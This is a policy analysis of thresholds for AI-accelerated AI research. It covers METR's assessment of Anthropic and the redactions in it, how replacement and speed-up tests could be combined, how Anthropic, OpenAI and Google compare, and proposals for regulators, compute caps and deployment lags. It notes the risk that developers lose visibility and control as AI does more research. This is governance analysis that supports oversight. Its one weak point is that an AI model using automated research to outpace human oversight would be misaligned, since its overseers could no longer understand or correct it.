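Outsiders can roughly check the speed-up on benchmarks, because METR published the slope and the range of alternatives. But Cotra reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for thinking AI was the main cause, so outsiders can't properly check AI's share of the speed-up. Much of the public case for the link to automation therefore rests on METR's judgment, which METR itself thought readers had to rely on "much more than would be ideal".

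Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was that the information could help other AI developers accelerate. McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were also commercially sensitive. The safety argument is real, because publishing a method that speeds up research could bring on the race that the threshold is meant to guard against. But it is a much weaker reason to withhold totals, such as the growth in research staff or in chips for experiments. Those would help readers judge the cause without teaching a rival how to copy it.

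Brinsa objected more to outsiders seeing so little of the evidence, and so late, than to the speed-up itself. If models help build their successors, a company that delays disclosure by a few months may develop a whole new generation in that time. Mowshowitz credited Anthropic with allowing the investigation and would accept the redactions if the alternative was no report. But he wanted Congress to see the full version, and endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. Congress could read the evidence in confidence, which would address Anthropic's concern about rivals better than publication would.

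### What changed after the determination

Anthropic's determination did not require it to stop training or withdraw a model. The policy's plans for this stage are the security research, alignment testing and logging described earlier, much of which was already under way. Better records are needed. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as Claude did more of the work, to the point where people might struggle to understand and control those processes.

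The policy's two rules on delay were also unlikely to apply. One depends on clear evidence that no rival is close behind. A week after the determination, OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating for self-improvement. The standard for that rating is lower than Anthropic's, but the rating still makes a long lead hard to show. The other rule depends on strong evidence that every comparable rival has contained its risks, which would be at least as hard to find.

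Mowshowitz had already concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone. On November 30, however, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced limited steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

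The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, welcomed the essay but thought it did not go far enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argued for pausing AI research as soon as possible and using the time to seek an international agreement. The group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. It estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

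That estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress, but the effect could be so small because researchers can continue smaller experiments while a large training run is delayed, and better methods from those experiments can make up for some of the lost time. The 14-day wait is aimed more directly at automated research. If a new model arrived every two months, the company would go without its best research tool for nearly a quarter of the time. But it could still use the previous model, so it would lose only the new model's advantage over that one.

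## Combining both kinds in one threshold

Replacement and speed-up can each happen without the other, so a threshold that covers both needs a test for jobs replaced, a test for speed-up, and a rule for combining them.

### Either test, both tests or a ladder

Suppose each test misses 30% of dangerous cases and gives a false alarm in 10% of safe ones, and the errors are independent. The rule for joining them then changes the results a great deal:

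| Rule | Dangerous cases missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One test alone | 30% | 10% |
| Either test is enough | 9% | 19% |
| The developer must meet both | 51% | 1% |

Real errors would overlap, because the same staff would judge both tests from the same records, so the differences would be smaller. Requiring both tests would also miss a company where AIs have replaced the researchers but a shortage of chips prevents a speed-up, and one where research is much faster but humans still direct it. No developer requires both, but doing so could make sense for a precaution that would do serious harm if triggered by a false alarm, such as an indefinite halt.

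If meeting either test is enough, the one that is easier to meet will decide most cases. Under Anthropic's policy, that will usually be the speed test, which requires several conditions to all hold. If an assessor thinks each of four independent conditions is 80% likely to hold, the chance that all four do is 41%. A policy should therefore specify whether the assessor judges the conditions one at a time or together.

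A ladder has a lower level with lighter precautions and a higher level with stricter ones, as with OpenAI's High and Critical levels. A wrong decision does less harm on a ladder because each step adds fewer requirements. The likely error is complacency, because staff who see almost nothing change at the lower level learn to treat crossing a threshold as routine.

The levels also need to be far enough apart to leave time to act. If a developer's speed-up rises by 0.1 a month, it takes five months to go from 1.5 to 2. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks. If an equally long assessment started when the developer reached 1.5, it would leave about two and a half months to prepare for the higher level.

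### One laboratory under every current policy

Applying each of the three policies to the same hypothetical laboratory, as if the policy were its own, shows how differently they work. The laboratory's effective compute normally grows ninefold a year but has grown 60-fold in the past year, about 1.86 times the usual pace (ln 60 / ln 9). AI does 80% of its research tasks and could replace a junior researcher, but not a whole team.

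| Threshold | Crossed? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: AI could replace all research staff | No | AI can't replace even one team |
| Anthropic: observed doubling | No | A doubling would be 81-fold growth |
| Anthropic: expected doubling | Unclear | It depends on the laboratory's forecast, and the policy doesn't say how far ahead to look |
| OpenAI High: help equal to a mid-career assistant for each researcher | Probably | 80% of the work is a lot of help, but the policy has no way to convert tasks into assistants |
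| OpenAI Critical: superhuman research agent | No | The AI can replace only a junior researcher |
| OpenAI Critical: five times the 2024 pace | No | This would require growth in 2024 of less than 2.3-fold |
| Google: substantial acceleration | Unclear | "Substantially" has no number |
| Google: AI could replace any team | No | AI can't replace a whole team |

The ability to replace a junior researcher doesn't cross any current threshold by itself, but until February 2026 it would have crossed Anthropic's AI R&D-4 threshold.

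OpenAI's High level depends on what "80% of tasks" means. If those tasks used to take 80% of researchers' hours, output could rise to as much as five times its old level, or 2.8 times if checking takes a fifth of the time the tasks used to take. An assistant as productive as the researcher would only double output. But if the tasks were short and took 30% of the hours, output could rise to at most 1.4 times its old level, less than with the assistant.

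Including both tests widens coverage, and the job evidence gives a rough check on how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Under the equal-weight formulas given earlier, five times the labour makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, which means 35-fold growth in effective compute. Including checking time reduces that to about 19-fold. AI would then account for roughly 70% of the acceleration in the first case and 40% in the second. The rest would have to come from something else, such as extra chips, or from researchers changing their methods to make more use of AI.

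### Changing one fact at a time

Each row changes one fact about the laboratory and leaves the others as they were:

| Change | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth is 81-fold | Yes, if no earlier three-generation period beat the usual pace, AI is a plausible cause and further acceleration is likely | Same as before | Acceleration still unclear, but harder to deny |
| The laboratory forecasts 90-fold growth next year | Yes, on the same conditions | Same as before | Same as before, because the acceleration must already have happened |
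| Extra chips caused all of the acceleration | No | High still probable, because it measures help to researchers | No |
| AI could replace one routine team at the same cost | Same as before | Same as before | Yes for automation, if "any team" means at least one |
| AI could replace the whole staff at four times their cost | Yes | Critical only if the AI is superhuman | Automation unclear, because it depends on whether "all-inclusive" costs cover the experiments |

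A small revision to the baseline can matter as much as a real change in the laboratory. If the laboratory's analysts lowered their estimate of usual growth from 9-fold to 7.7-fold, the same 60-fold growth would count as a doubling of the rate of progress.

In the case with extra chips, only OpenAI's High level probably still applies, because of the AI's help rather than the pace. The strain on oversight is the same as before, but none of the three speed tests would detect it.

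### A drafting checklist

Many of the unclear results come from gaps in the policies. The table compares the current policies from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on the ten points a drafter has to settle. "Silent" means the policy leaves that point open.

| Point to settle | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object measured | Work of all research staff, or "AI aggregate capabilities"; silent on which measure to use | Help to researchers (High); a superhuman agent or time per model generation (Critical); silent on what counts as a generation | Work of a research team, or "AI progress"; silent on how to measure progress |
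| Number | 2 | One assistant per researcher (High); 5 (Critical) | Silent |
| Baseline | Pace expected without significant AI help, and fastest past pace without it; silent on the years | 2024 | "Historical rates"; silent on the years |
| Duration of the speed-up | Silent | "Several months" (Critical) | Silent |
| Observed or forecast | Either | Observed for the speed-up, but a forecast of Critical calls for extra safeguards | Observed for acceleration; ability is enough for automation |
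| Attribution | Automation is a plausible cause of much of the doubling | The model causes the improvement; silent on the standard of proof | The model's use causes the acceleration; silent on the standard of proof |
| Cost of the AI | Up to 5 times the cost of staff | Silent | "Approximately comparable" |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | An "appropriate governance function"; silent on who that is |
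| What the developer publishes | A risk report every three to six months, with redactions | Test results and reasons for major releases, possibly redacted | Information for governments about serious unmitigated risks; silent on telling the public |
| What follows | Mostly work already planned; delay only in certain competitive situations | Stronger security (High); a halt until safeguards are specified (Critical) | Stronger security, and a safety case before release or high-risk internal use |

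Anthropic's text is the most complete on causes and forecasts, but it doesn't specify how long a doubling has to last. OpenAI's has the clearest baseline, and Google's has the most gaps on speed.

A drafter could combine the better parts in a ladder where either test is enough:

- **Lower level:** AI could do the jobs that entry-level researchers held in 2024, at up to five times their cost and with no more supervision than they received. Or progress on a named capabilities index, over the past six months or in the forecast for the next six, is at least 1.5 times its 2022–2024 average.
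- **Higher level:** AI could do the work of every research team, at up to five times the cost and with no more supervision than the teams received. Or progress on the same index, over the same periods, is at least twice that average.

The lower level could require complete logs of AI research work, access for an outside evaluator and a safety case for internal use. The higher level could limit the use of computing power or new models for research. The evaluator would report the cause of a speed-up, because the cause affects which limit would work. The precautions could start before the evaluator had proved the cause.

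The hypothetical laboratory would cross the lower level on the job test, and also on the speed test if the index tracks effective compute. It wouldn't cross the higher level unless it forecast a doubling. The factor of 1.5 is a judgment, chosen mainly to leave time before the factor reaches 2. Anyone adopting this wording would also need to publish the list of 2024 tasks and the rule for replacing old benchmarks.

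### Who should decide

At all three companies, the developer decides whether it has crossed its own threshold, though crossing it can bring expense and delay. Anthropic concedes in its policy that this is not ideal, and that it would probably be best for third parties to determine which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic suggests that auditors or standards bodies could do this through voluntary agreements until governments set up such a system.

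Under its voluntary arrangement with Anthropic, METR could disagree with the company in public, but it couldn't declare the threshold crossed or impose consequences based on its findings. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to comparing such evaluators to bank regulators, because bank regulators are effective only when serious government penalties back them up.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) partly answers this by proposing legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. In the passages Lifland quotes, government agencies or organisations they license would test frontier models. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if the risk to the public were unacceptable. Lifland expects disputed judgment calls under any such system because the science of risk assessment is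 immature, but still thinks such a system is better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

Three bills before the US Congress, called SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER, would each create a regulator with similar powers in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). Each bill would have the new regulator run an evaluation regime for advanced AI and would let the government block dangerous models. MONITOR would go furthest on releases by requiring approval before each one. But approval at release comes late for a model that is already doing research inside the company.

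A regulator would have weaknesses too. It would depend on developers for most of the data, might struggle to hire people who can interpret it, and could come under political pressure to favour particular companies. It would be sensible for the developer to supply the records, a licensed evaluator to estimate the speed-up and test the job criteria, and the regulator to decide how to respond. The evaluator's access and income shouldn't depend on the developer it assesses.

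### Should the trigger be a fixed number?

The main argument for a fixed number is that everyone can agree on it before anyone knows which companies it will affect. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) argues against relying on case-by-case safety arguments because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to let development continue, and they might treat companies differently for reasons unrelated to safety. Westover compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may work less well than expected.

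These are good reasons for firm rules, but a number can seem more precise than it is. Even METR's estimate for Anthropic has a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz, which puts a trigger of 2 well inside the margin of error. A developer might also time its models or choose its benchmarks to stay at 1.95. The number could also become outdated if the index stopped measuring the abilities that matter for research.

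One remedy is to include the uncertainty in the rule. Suppose the invented laboratory's estimate of 1.86 has an error margin proportionally as wide as the one METR gave for its main benchmark analysis (1.5 to 2.8). The true figure then has about a one-in-three chance of being at least 2. A policy could require the precautions whenever an outside evaluator puts that chance above 20%. With the same margin, any estimate above about 1.75 would trigger them, so the laboratory would cross the higher level. Such a rule gives developers a reason to share better data, because with a narrower margin their estimates can get closer to 2 before the precautions apply. The policy also has to fix the method for calculating the uncertainty, because the result can depend on it.

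Some proposals set a number for one of the inputs to progress instead of measuring progress itself. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor verifying the figures. The companies would then shift chips away from capabilities research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping such research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay a runaway acceleration by a year. The cap would be a drastic cut for their sample company, which uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research.

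Computing power is easier to audit than the pace of progress, and a cap on it doesn't require anyone to prove what caused a speed-up. But companies would dispute which work counts as capabilities research, and better AI researchers could get more out of each permitted experiment. The main alternative is a lag, which lets developers use only older models for AI research, or a freeze, which bars models above a chosen capability level from that work. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), elifland and romeo consider caps similarly good or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately and the others have more effect later.

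These limits could apply from a fixed date, as Westover wants, or start when a developer crosses a threshold. A fixed date avoids the danger of noticing acceleration too late, but it could slow useful work before there is evidence of acceleration. Waiting for a threshold avoids that slowdown but only helps if the evidence arrives in time.

Amodei's proposed waiting period combines a numerical rule with an agency's judgment. Developers could not use a significantly more capable model to help improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could substantially lengthen the wait. Lifland estimates that such a wait would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that the 14-day version Anthropic is trying would delay it by about two weeks if it stayed in place throughout. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to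 put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own wait could get longer over time.

The agency's discretion in this proposal works in only one direction, and a numerical threshold could work the same way. The regulator could impose precautions below a speed-up of 2 if other evidence suggested danger, but could not waive them above it. That would limit the damage from a poorly chosen number, though a regulator that used this power too freely could stop research that posed little danger.
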